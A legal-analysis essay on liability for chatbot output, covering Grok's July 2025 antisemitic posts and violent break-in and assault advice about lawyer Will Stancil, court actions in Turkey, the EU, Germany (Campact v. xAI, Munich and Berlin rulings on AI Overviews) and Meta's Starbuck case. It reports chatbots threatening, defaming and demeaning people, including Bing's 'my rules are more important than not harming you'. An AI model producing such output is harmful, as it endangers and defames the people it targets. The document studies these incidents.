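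Grok's explanation for the posts deserves less weight than it got. In several replies to users on 8 July, it wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The House members quoted this to Musk and based their first question on it. But a language model has no access to its maker's change log. Grok did have access to posts on X, where many people were making the same claim that day, and it had instructions to match their tone.

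#### A surname from a web search

Grok 4 had a smaller version of the same problem within a week. When a user asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found jokes and news reports about MechaHitler, and gave that as its name. On 15 July, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation of this fault and of a second one. When asked for its opinion on a subject, Grok 4 would look up what xAI or Musk had said about it and give the same view.

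This happened because the posts of 8 July had become search results. No one had to bait the model, and the instruction to mirror a thread played no part. Deleting the posts from X couldn't prevent it, because by then thousands of other pages repeated the name. xAI fixed the fault by telling the model, in another line of the prompt, that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity, and that it should avoid searching in such cases. The company later added the words "even when asked". The patch covers only questions about Grok, so it doesn't protect a person whose name brings up a false story in the same kind of search.

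### Turkey's court order

The first legal measure came from Turkey and concerned posts other than the antisemitic ones. Grok had answered users' questions about political and religious figures with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and of the Prophet Muhammad. The Ankara prosecutor's office opened an investigation on its own initiative and applied for an access ban, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a court blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July. It was the country's first ban on content from an AI tool.

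Turkish authorities obtained a wide ban on Grok but never put it into effect, although many headlines announced that Turkey had banned the bot. A narrower order from Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace covered about 50 posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found Grok still accessible inside the country on 14 July. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* later established that X had removed some of the 50 posts and hidden others from users in Turkey.

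The investigation relied on laws against insult, including Article 299 of the penal code, which punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison. The order blocking the 50 posts cited national security and public order. The judge could issue it within a day without deciding whether the author was Grok, xAI or the user who had prompted Grok, because a blocking order applies to a post regardless of who wrote it. A prosecution for insult would need a defendant who made the insult, and no prosecution is known to have followed.

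The same feature makes such orders easy to abuse. Turkish authorities blocked more than 300,000 web addresses in 2024, and they regularly use the insult laws against journalists. In September 2025 a court ordered a ban on the whole @grok account under Article 8/A of Law 5651, Turkey's internet law, again citing national security and public order. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported on 11 September that nobody had yet applied the ban and that the court's name was still unknown.

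Some dates in coverage of the Turkish case may be wrong or misleading. Mediaite reports that prosecutors opened their investigation late on Monday 7 July, which would mean the abuse occurred before xAI's 16-hour period began. But it also dates the court's decision to Tuesday, a day earlier than Reuters does, so both of its dates may be a day early. Anadolu Agency's *Grok Mercek Altında* (2026), a dossier from the state news agency whose title means "Grok under scrutiny", is dated 19 August 2026 and could be mistaken for news of a new investigation. It describes events from July 2025, including the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, and the European Commission's response to a letter from Poland.

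### Poland's letter to the Commission

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, on 9 July. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his request that the Commission open an investigation into an alleged breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He based the request on systemic risks to fundamental rights, according to Tar (2025), *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*. He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

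This approach also avoids the question of authorship, though in a different way. Gawkowski had to persuade the Commission that X had failed to assess and reduce the risks of a product it had built into its service. He didn't have to show that X had committed an offence by publishing any one post. A day of Hitler posts was good evidence of X's failure to manage those risks.

The Commission moved slowly. A spokesperson confirmed on 10 July that the letter had arrived, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). That article mistakenly dated Grok's Holocaust remarks of May to the same week. The following Monday, the Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a technical meeting, according to Kolodny's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*. It didn't send a formal request for information until 19 September.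 The request included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission announcement carried by IT-Online.

By November there were new complaints of hate speech. The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier called Grok's output "appalling" and contrary to Europe's values (Reuters, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025). On 26 January 2026, more than six months after Gawkowski's letter, the Commission opened the formal investigation he had asked for. By then sexualised images had become the more pressing concern.

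### Questions from Congress

American legislators had no comparable law to invoke, because praise for Hitler is lawful speech in the United States, whoever says it. Some wrote letters instead. In one, published by the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), twenty members of the House, all but one Democrats, asked Musk seven questions, including what xAI had changed before the 4 July announcement, what in Grok's training had led to the posts and which safeguards had been in place.

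A second letter followed on 21 July from fourteen senators and two House members, led by the Democrat Jacky Rosen and the Republican James Lankford. The legislators asked which tests xAI ran before an update, whether any of them checked for antisemitism, and whether the company had followed its usual process in May and July. They also asked what had become of the "checks and measures" xAI promised after the unauthorised modification in May, and set a deadline of 11 August.

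Neither letter could compel an answer, though a committee subpoena could have. Lim replied to the House members in August. Much of the text Jewish Insider published from her letter closely follows the post-mortem, and it lists fixes that included more testing before release. The published text covers the 7 July update but not the improvements Musk had advertised on 4 July. Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who had led the House letter, said he was encouraged by the thorough response, but warned that companies racing to build the most successful product had to guard against bigoted outputs.

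Within days of the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth $200 million for a version of Grok. Ten Jewish House Democrats then wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether Musk could alter that version's answers on his own.

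## Grok's violent posts about a named person

On 8 July 2025, the same day it praised Hitler, Grok published violent and sexual posts about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and political commentator. Stancil had run for the Minnesota House of Representatives as a Democrat the year before and had about 100,000 followers on X, many of them hostile. Lubin reports in *Grok's latest disturbing messages* that Stancil became a target after he drew attention to another Grok post that appeared to endorse rape.

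One user asked Grok how to break into Stancil's house and then how to assault him. Grok gave practical advice on both, and used the times of Stancil's posts to estimate when he would be asleep. The user's account has since disappeared from X, according to *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025). Other users asked for scenes of rape and murder and for ways to dispose of the body. In some replies Grok described itself as the attacker. The Advocate's *Elon Musk's Grok AI gave instructions how to rob and rape* reported that it also told readers to "stay legal, folks".

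Stancil counted hundreds of these posts by the end of the day. He kept screenshots, but X deleted many of the posts, so outsiders can no longer check his count. It is also uncertain how many people wrote the prompts. Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, mention several users, while The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports hundreds.

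xAI switched off Grok's written replies on Tuesday afternoon, but Lubin found the break-in advice still online the next morning.

### What Stancil and xAI did next

In MPR News' *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* (2025), Stancil said Grok had previously refused such prompts, and he blamed xAI for removing that protection. He compared the change to taking the seat belts off a roller coaster. But he was more afraid of the people writing the prompts than of the bot. "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," he told The Minnesota Star Tribune. Less than four weeks earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home.

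xAI did not respond to Saeedy's request for comment. The Grok account's statement that evening promised a ban on hate speech but didn't mention threats. A hate-speech filter could easily miss posts like these, which attacked one man and not a group. When CNN asked Grok about Stancil on Wednesday, it replied that it had not threatened "Will Stancil or anyone else".

Stancil wrote that it was "lawyer time", and MPR News reported that he was in the early stages of legal action. As of December 2026, he does not appear to have sued, and there is no known police investigation. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database entry on the case still contained only two reports, both from July 2025. xAI doesn't appear to have pursued the users either. Its first lawsuit against a user came a year later and concerned images of child sexual abuse, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who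 is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Stancil may still have time to sue, since Minnesota generally allows two years for claims over intentional injury and longer for negligence. He told reporters in July that he would stay on X, but according to the Wikipedia article *Will Stancil*, he stopped posting there in mid-December 2025.

### The American test for threats

An American prosecutor who charges someone with making a threat must prove that the words were a true threat of violence, which depends on how the recipient would understand them. The prosecutor must also prove something about the speaker's state of mind, but not that the speaker planned an attack.

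In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court decided what mental state the law requires of a speaker accused of making threats. Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking for sending unwanted online messages to the musician Coles Whalen. The state had applied an objective standard, asking only how a reasonable person would see the messages and not how Counterman understood them. The Supreme Court vacated the conviction, according to MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado*.

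*Counterman v. Colorado* (Kagan, 2023) requires the state to show recklessness, meaning that the defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the communications as threatening violence. The court could have accepted the less demanding standard of negligence, under which a speaker is guilty if a reasonable person would have recognised the message as threatening. Suppose a man texts his former girlfriend "you won't see Friday" and later says it was a joke. He was reckless if he realised she might take it seriously and sent it anyway, but at most negligent if that never crossed his mind, however obvious it would have been to anyone else.

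The court accepted that its rule would let some frightening speech go unpunished. According to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the court reasoned that without a requirement about the speaker's state of mind, people would hold back lawful speech for fear of misjudging how it would sound.

#### The prompting user

The user who asked about the break-in fits the test best among the possible defendants. The questions were public, named Stancil, and together described a burglary and a rape. A jury could find that they conveyed an intention to attack him, regardless of how Grok answered.

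The user's obvious defence, that he was trolling to see what the bot would say, may fail because recklessness is enough. A troll who knows that Stancil is reading and may well be frightened has the required state of mind, even if he would never go near the house. He could still argue that no sensible reader would take a question to a chatbot as a serious plan.

Users who asked Grok for a violent story about Stancil are harder to convict, because Grok wrote most of the frightening words. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* argues that generated text can't be attributed solely to either the user or the chatbot. A court might decide that a user who asks a chatbot for a threat has made the threat himself, as if he had dictated it to a secretary. The comparison is imperfect, because a person dictating chooses the words and these users let Grok invent the details.

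#### The company

American law can hold a corporation criminally responsible for what its employees do and know at work. xAI's responsibility would therefore depend on whether any employee recognised the risk of threatening posts and disregarded it. Grok's replies could appear without anyone at xAI reading them first, so for most replies there may have been no such employee.

The case is stronger for posts from later on 8 July, because xAI had noticed bad replies by then and left the bot running. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone knew about the posts on Stancil or expected posts like them, not just that someone knew Grok was praising Hitler. General awareness that language models sometimes produce violent text can't be enough, because every chatbot developer would then meet the test.

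The evidence would be in xAI's internal messages and logs. Stancil seems to have had this in mind when he invited lawyers to sue X and "do some really fun discovery". In discovery, each side of an American lawsuit can demand the other's documents. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) cites the Stanford law professor Nate Persily on whether Grok's outbursts came from many users prodding it or from flawed instructions. In Stancil's case there is good evidence of both, because the users' prompts were public and xAI itself blamed the instructions that went live the night before.

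#### The bot

Grok fails both parts of the test. Readers know Grok can't come to anyone's house, so its first-person fantasy doesn't convey a plan to act. The break-in advice was more dangerous, but it was guidance for other people rather than a statement of what Grok would do.

The mental element is harder to establish. "Stay legal, folks" would be damaging evidence against a human author because it suggests the author saw the danger and carried on. From a language model, it may only reflect how often such disclaimers follow such advice in its training data. Even if a model can in some sense recognise a risk, there would be no defendant, because Grok is not a legal person and can't be fined or jailed.

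A prosecutor would have had a much easier case if one person had written all these posts, because that person would have chosen the words and known how Stancil was likely to read them. In July 2025, users knew how he was likely to read the posts, but Grok generated most of the words. xAI controlled Grok, but no public evidence shows that its staff knew about these posts while Grok was publishing them.

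### Other claims and their weak points

Several other areas of American law don't depend on the true-threat test. In civil suits, xAI could invoke Section 230, though Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that no court has set a clear rule for answers a platform generates.

In a negligence claim, Stancil could argue that xAI failed to take reasonable care when it changed Grok's instructions. He would have to prove that a careful company would have foreseen the posts, even if nobody at xAI did. Injury would be harder to prove, because courts rarely award damages in negligence for fear alone. Minnesota generally requires that the distress had physical symptoms and that the plaintiff was in danger of physical impact, and nobody is known to have gone to Stancil's house.

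Butler (2025), in *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, prefers product liability because it gives companies a reason to install safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Her model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The court acknowledged that words and ideas are not generally products, but allowed claims based on defects in the app's design. It also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

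Stancil's roller-coaster comparison is in effect a product-liability argument. Plaintiffs in many states must show that a safer design was feasible, and it helps him that, by his account, Grok had refused similar requests two days earlier. The strongest objection is that his injury comes from what Grok's words said, so a court could treat the design-defect claim as an attempt to punish speech. *Garcia* would be of limited help, because it was a preliminary ruling by a trial court and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Ashley St. Clair took the same approach against xAI in her suit over sexualised images, which called Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to The Verge.

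**Incitement.** Advice on attacking a named man looks like encouragement to commit a crime, which the government can punish under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. Imminence is very hard to prove here because Grok was answering questions, some of them framed as hypothetical, from people who might have been anywhere in the world. Purpose is again a problem because Grok has no mind to form one.

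Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, suggested that lawyers could call some of Grok's output cyberstalking because it repeatedly targeted someone in ways that could cause fear. Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law, reproduced her comments from The Washington Post. The federal cyberstalking law requires at least two acts that form a course of conduct, and an intent such as to harass or intimidate. A user who spent an afternoon repeatedly prompting Grok to post about Stancil could meet both conditions. Someone who asked once probably couldn't, and single requests from hundreds of strangers don't add up to one person's course of conduct. Grok's account posted repeatedly, but it had no intent of its own.

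Giving a would-be burglar a plan can make someone an accomplice, but in this case there was apparently no burglary to assist. Even if someone had used Grok's advice, a prosecutor would have to show that xAI meant to help the crime succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court read a related civil rule narrowly, holding that platforms had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to keep the group's supporters off their services.

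Product liability looks like Stancil's best claim against xAI, and harassment the best charge against any user who persisted. Neither is easy.

### How English law would treat the same posts

England has a newer offence that fits online threats more closely. Section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message threatening death or serious harm, which expressly includes rape. The sender must intend to make someone who encounters the message fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether it will have that effect. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

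The mental standard is therefore close to *Counterman*'s, and Grok would fail it for the same reason. The main difference is that under section 182, a person also "sends" a message by causing it to be sent or published. A user who got Grok to publish a threat against Stancil therefore couldn't avoid liability just because Grok had written it. The prosecution would still have to show that the reply conveyed a threat, which is easier for a promise of violence than for a lurid story.

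The same section says that the provider of an internet service through which someone sends a message doesn't count as its sender. Parliament wrote this with ordinary platforms in mind. X could rely on it, and xAI would probably try to, but the description poorly fits a company whose own software composed the message. The English offence therefore makes it easier to hold the user liable, but does little to settle whether xAI is liable too.

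### Bing and Gemini in private

Two earlier chatbots were hostile to the person they were talking to. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot what it thought of him. He had recently published its confidential instructions, and Bing found his tweets about them through a web search. It told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you," and added that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited chats to five turns.

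In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for help with homework about the problems of older adults when it generated a message that called him a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." Google called the message nonsensical, said it had violated company policy and promised to prevent similar ones.

Neither man had asked for a threat against anybody. Von Hagen had provoked Bing, but Reddy appears to have been asking ordinary questions. A prosecutor would therefore have no malicious user to charge, only a company that hadn't seen the message and a bot that couldn't carry it out. Gemini told Reddy to die but didn't say that anyone would kill him, so its message wasn't a threat in the legal sense.

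A private message also poses a different danger from a public post. Hundreds of strangers could read Grok's posts about Stancil, compete to produce worse ones and perhaps act on them. Von Hagen and Reddy were the only readers of their exchanges until they published them. The main risk of a private message is that the reader may harm himself. Reddy told CBS News that such a message could push someone who was alone and in a bad mental state over the edge. *Garcia* is a closer precedent for that kind of injury than for Stancil's, because the person harmed in that case was also the one using the chatbot.

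## Campact v. xAI: a false statement in a public reply

Stancil's claims against xAI remain untested. Campact, a German association that runs political campaigns, went to court over a much milder post and obtained an order against the company within seven weeks.

On 6 August 2025 Grok answered an X user in German with a list of five organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The entry for Campact read, in translation, "High share from federal funds; politically active." Grok named "Tagesschau", a television news programme, and "Bundestag reports" as its sources, without identifying a specific report. Campact is in fact funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, and lacks the tax-privileged status that many German associations have. It learned of the claim because the exchange was public, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

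### The Hamburg court's reasoning

The Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) granted an interim injunction on 23 September 2025. Its reasons, published as LG Hamburg (2025), fill about a page.

The court first considered jurisdiction, since xAI is an American company. It relied on the post being in German, appearing under another German post and addressing German users about a German association (the order says "respondent" here but must mean Campact). It did not rely on X being available in Germany, so an English reply about Campact might have been a harder case. Campact is based in Verden, in Lower Saxony, but people in Hamburg could also read the post. The Hamburg appeal court has since restricted forum shopping in online personality-rights cases, according to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026).

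The judges then dispensed with an oral hearing. The post was still online after nearly seven weeks, and Campact had acted quickly.

The court found that an average reader would understand the post to mean that Campact receives public money. This is a statement of fact, not an opinion, because evidence can prove or disprove it. The court treated the statement as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings because Campact denied receiving state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI had the burden of proof. Nobody had examined Campact's accounts.

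A claimant normally has to show that a statement is false. German courts reverse this burden of proof when the statement damages a reputation, following the criminal law of defamation, under which the speaker bears the risk that a damaging claim can't be proved. The Hamburg judges found Grok's claim damaging in its context, so xAI had to support it. Because these were interim proceedings, xAI needed only enough evidence to make the claim credible, not full proof. It had the opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point.

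The court dealt with machine authorship in two sentences. It saw no reason to think that X users discount @grok's posts merely because software writes them. If anything, it reasoned, users would give the posts more weight, because Grok presented its statements to users as based on facts. Users' habit of asking Grok to check facts somewhat supports this.

The judges held that xAI was responsible for the posts as operator of the account, because it had "at any rate" made them its own by presenting them there. The order records no dispute about whether xAI was the right company to sue.

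### One sentence, for the time being

The injunction forbids xAI to make or spread the statement. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, payable to the state, not to Campact, or up to six months' detention. The order reproduces Grok's whole list but bans only the underlined words, and its reasons concern only Campact, so it leaves open whether Grok was right about the other four organisations. Campact received no damages because an interim injunction doesn't provide them. The court set the value in dispute at €10,000, a figure used to calculate fees.

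When heise online later asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, it correctly answered no. It added that it respected the law and adjusted its responses accordingly. These answers don't prove that xAI had changed anything, because Grok could have found press reports about the injunction in a web search.

No appeal or judgment in the main proceedings is known as of December 2026. heise online described the main proceedings as pending, but many German press disputes end at the interim stage because the losing side accepts the order as final. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, a March 2026 entry in its incident monitor, is most likely a late report of the 2025 order, not news of a second judgment. The entry's AI-generated summary describes the same false claim and mentions no new decision.

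### Making a statement one's own

German courts have long used the idea of adopting a statement (*sich zu eigen machen*) to decide when a publisher must answer for someone else's words. If a reader comments under a newspaper article that Anna Berg stole €40,000, the newspaper is only hosting the comment. If its editors then print the accusation as their own finding, they have adopted it, and the law treats them as if they had made it themselves.

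The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set out the test in a 2018 case about search engines. A company adopts content if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for it. The court added that judges should be cautious about finding adoption.

The Hamburg judges didn't work through this test, but @grok would very likely pass it. The account carries the product's name, and readers of its posts have no other author to attribute them to. The doctrine is still an awkward fit because it assumes that the statement was originally someone else's. The judges' phrase "at any rate" suggests that they noticed this and saw no need to decide whether the words had been xAI's from the start.

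Their reasoning is also very broad. If presenting a reply on the account is enough for xAI to adopt it, then xAI adopts everything Grok posts, including sentences that users dictate, as they did with Tay. The full test might produce a different result for dictated sentences, because anyone reading the thread could see that the words were the user's.

#### Private chats and reposts

The Hamburg court's wording doesn't directly apply to private chats, because they involve no public account. The OECD entry limits the operator's liability to publicly accessible answers, but the order contains no such condition. The operator would probably still be liable for an answer in a private chat, because it delivers the answer under its product's name.

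The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026 in a case about a cosmetic practice's website. The practice's chatbot had wrongly told an inquirer that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. The court treated the bot as a technical means by which the practice talked to customers. The practice objected that the bot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given those answers. The judges replied that the practice had decided to use the bot and could control what it said. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision on another company's chatbot. But the Hamm court applied unfair-competition law, under which the issue was whether a business had misled consumers,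 so its judgment offers only indirect support in a dispute about reputation.

Finding out about a chatbot's false statement is a greater obstacle to suing over it than the law is. Campact could sue because it could see the post. If Grok had generated the same statement in private chats with a hundred people, Campact would have depended on one of them to pass on a screenshot.

Responsibility for a repost depends on how the user shares Grok's answer. X's repost function leaves the answer under @grok's name, so xAI is still presenting it. A user who posts a screenshot with the words "Campact lives off your taxes" has personally adopted the claim, while one who asks "is this true?" probably hasn't. xAI might also be liable for the screenshot, because German law extends liability to anyone whose conduct caused the harm in a way that wasn't wholly improbable, and people often copy chatbots' posts.

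### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court decided a question that the Hamburg judges had left open. It held in LG München I (2026) that the AI-written summaries above Google's search results are Google's own statements. This was also an interim ruling, but the court held a hearing at which Google defended itself, and it gave much fuller reasons.

The claimants were two related Munich publishers. When someone typed the name of one of them into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, the resulting overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. It also linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. Its first cited source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the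 publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. They attributed these claims to Google because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

#### Users who know to check

Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know they need to, because AI-generated information shouldn't be trusted blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected it as a defence. A person who makes a false statement isn't excused because a reader could discover the error by further research.

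The court drew on German press law, which protects people against false headlines even if the article inside corrects them, because some readers see only the front page. The overview was likewise self-contained, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check every link behind it. An American court has given more weight to warnings about a chatbot's errors.

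The argument would be weaker still for Grok's post about Campact. Google supplied links, but a reader who wanted to check Grok's claim had only the name of a news programme and a mention of parliamentary reports.

#### Why the search-engine rule didn't apply

German law normally makes a search engine liable for what it finds only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that there is so much material online that people couldn't use the internet without search engines, and a search engine can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Google's summary, because ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can compare the summary with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. Both points apply at least as well to Grok, since people can read X without a reply bot.

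They were also concerned about a gap in protection. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for a connection those sites had never asserted. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

The court banned eight claims about the first publisher and seven about the second, but refused to ban the claim that both worked with a particular debt collector. Working with a debt collector is not disreputable enough to reverse the burden of proof, so the publishers had to disprove the claim, and they had offered no evidence. Campact might have lost on the same ground if the Hamburg judges had not considered the claim about state funding damaging.

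A statement quoted by Xpert.Digital announced an appeal. No decision on one is known.

### The opposite view in Berlin

Four days later, a Berlin court reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same Google feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that Google had not adopted those answers. It found that a reasonably attentive user recognises them as a new format for search results, and that Google has no determining influence on their content, which depends on what others have published.

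SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers the two rulings compatible. The Berlin texts largely kept to their sources, while the Munich overview invented connections, and the test in trade mark law is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication. These differences explain the outcomes, but the courts still disagreed about control. The Munich judges relied on Google's influence over its algorithms, while the Berlin judges denied that Google determined the content.

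In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich converging, but doesn't discuss Berlin. xAI could try applying the Berlin reasoning to replies that faithfully summarise a source. That reasoning would help less with the Campact post, which appeared under Grok's own name and without a list of search results.

### Objections to strict operator liability

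Grok posts too many replies a day for an operator to check each one before it appears, so no employee could have known in advance that one would be wrong about Campact's finances. The Munich court suggested comparing answers with the sources automatically. In the Hamm case, the practice stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. This is good evidence that operators can correct an error they know about, but not that they could have predicted it.

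The objection is much weaker because a German court can order a company to stop without finding it at fault. Damages generally require fault, and so do fines for breaching an injunction, a requirement the Hamm court included in its order. An operator that makes an unforeseeable mistake and promptly corrects it is therefore more likely to face legal costs than financial ruin. The Munich judges were also willing to consider that a duty to check might begin only when the operator receives a complaint. Google had already received one on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

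A more serious worry is that operators will suppress accurate criticism. Someone who asks whether a company is running a scam may badly need the answer. Google could point to many complaints by the publishers' customers, but the court didn't accept anonymous reviews as evidence that the allegations were true. A newspaper can produce its reporter's notes and witnesses, while a chatbot's operator usually has only the pages the model retrieved, so the operator's safest course may be to make the bot refuse such questions.

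PPC Land describes a somewhat reassuring Frankfurt decision of September 2025, in which surgeons lost their case over an AI Overview about a medical procedure because the court found the text was not false when read in full. The Munich judges gave the operator's freedom of speech less weight, reasoning that an AI-generated opinion expresses an algorithm's result rather than anyone's conviction. This reasoning leaves out the interest of readers, who can benefit from a true warning whether a person or an AI wrote it.

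Operators can also argue that the blame belongs to the user who asked or the website that supplied the claim. Contract terms that make users responsible for a bot's output don't answer Campact's case, because it was not suing as a user. Where a model accurately repeats a false post, the post's author may be liable too, and the gap that troubled the Munich judges is smaller. But the victim still has reason to pursue the operator, because removing the original post doesn't remove the chatbot's version.

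## Meta AI, the Starbuck suits and American defamation law

The German courts could forbid a false statement without deciding what anyone at xAI or Google knew about it. American courts rarely issue such orders before a trial, and a defamation suit there is mostly a claim for money. The plaintiff generally has to show that the company was at fault, so it matters what the company decided in advance about its chatbot's answers and what people told it afterwards.

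On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) disclosed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

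### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to produce a falsehood about a real person as long as it added that the claim was untrue. The document's example was an article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, a claim the standards classed as "verifiably false". Such a label gives legal protection, because a statement can't defame anyone unless readers could take it as fact. But that protection depends on the label staying with the claim. If someone crops the label out of a screenshot, the rumour circulates in the chatbot's words, and Meta would struggle to argue that it believed the claim.

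The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race. The exception allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white ...". The rules on violence that Reuters described concerned pictures. They allowed Meta AI to show someone punching or kicking an adult, even an elderly one, or a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not the man attacking her with it. Reuters didn't mention any rule on written threats like the ones Grok had posted about Stancil a month earlier.

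The passages that caused the outcry allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, although Meta's own lawyers had approved them. Stone also said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged. The company did not comment on the examples about race, the British royal and violence, and declined to provide the updated document.

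Politicians reacted quickly and focused mostly on children. Senator Hawley (2025), a Republican who chairs the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day, telling Meta to preserve its records and produce documents. According to Dawn, his two questions were whether Meta's AI products enable "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harm to children" and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. A letter of 19 August, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), addressed more than romance and noted that nobody outside Meta knew whether the revisions covered violent and false content for children.

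Forty-four state attorneys general also wrote to demand stronger protection for children, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. In late August Meta announced stricter training for conversations with teenagers about self-harm, sex and eating disorders. On 18 September Hawley sent document requests to Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). No inquiry appears to have pursued the rule on false statements about adults.

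That rule covered only the easy case, in which a user asks for an invented story and gets one with a label. Meta AI's false statements about the activist Robby Starbuck had no label, because neither the user nor the software had identified them as false.

### Starbuck v. Meta

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024, while he was targeting Harley-Davidson, one of its dealerships posted a screenshot in which Meta AI linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck said he had been at home in Tennessee that day. He asked Meta to retract the claim and find its cause.

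Starbuck said Meta AI kept making the accusation for months. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's memorandum, reports that he also complained of output accusing him of Holocaust denial. He alleged that Meta eventually responded by removing his name from the chatbot's written answers. In April 2025 he sued in Delaware. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

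The two sides settled in August 2025, shortly before Reuters published Meta's rules. Meta agreed to take Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, and the other terms are secret. Feiner, in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, treats the outcome as a surrender. But Meta had non-legal reasons to settle. techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now* places the deal among a series of hires that seemed meant to calm the company's critics on the right. The case sets no precedent because no judge ruled on Starbuck's claim, but it shows that a complaint can give a plaintiff leverage.

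### What an American plaintiff has to prove

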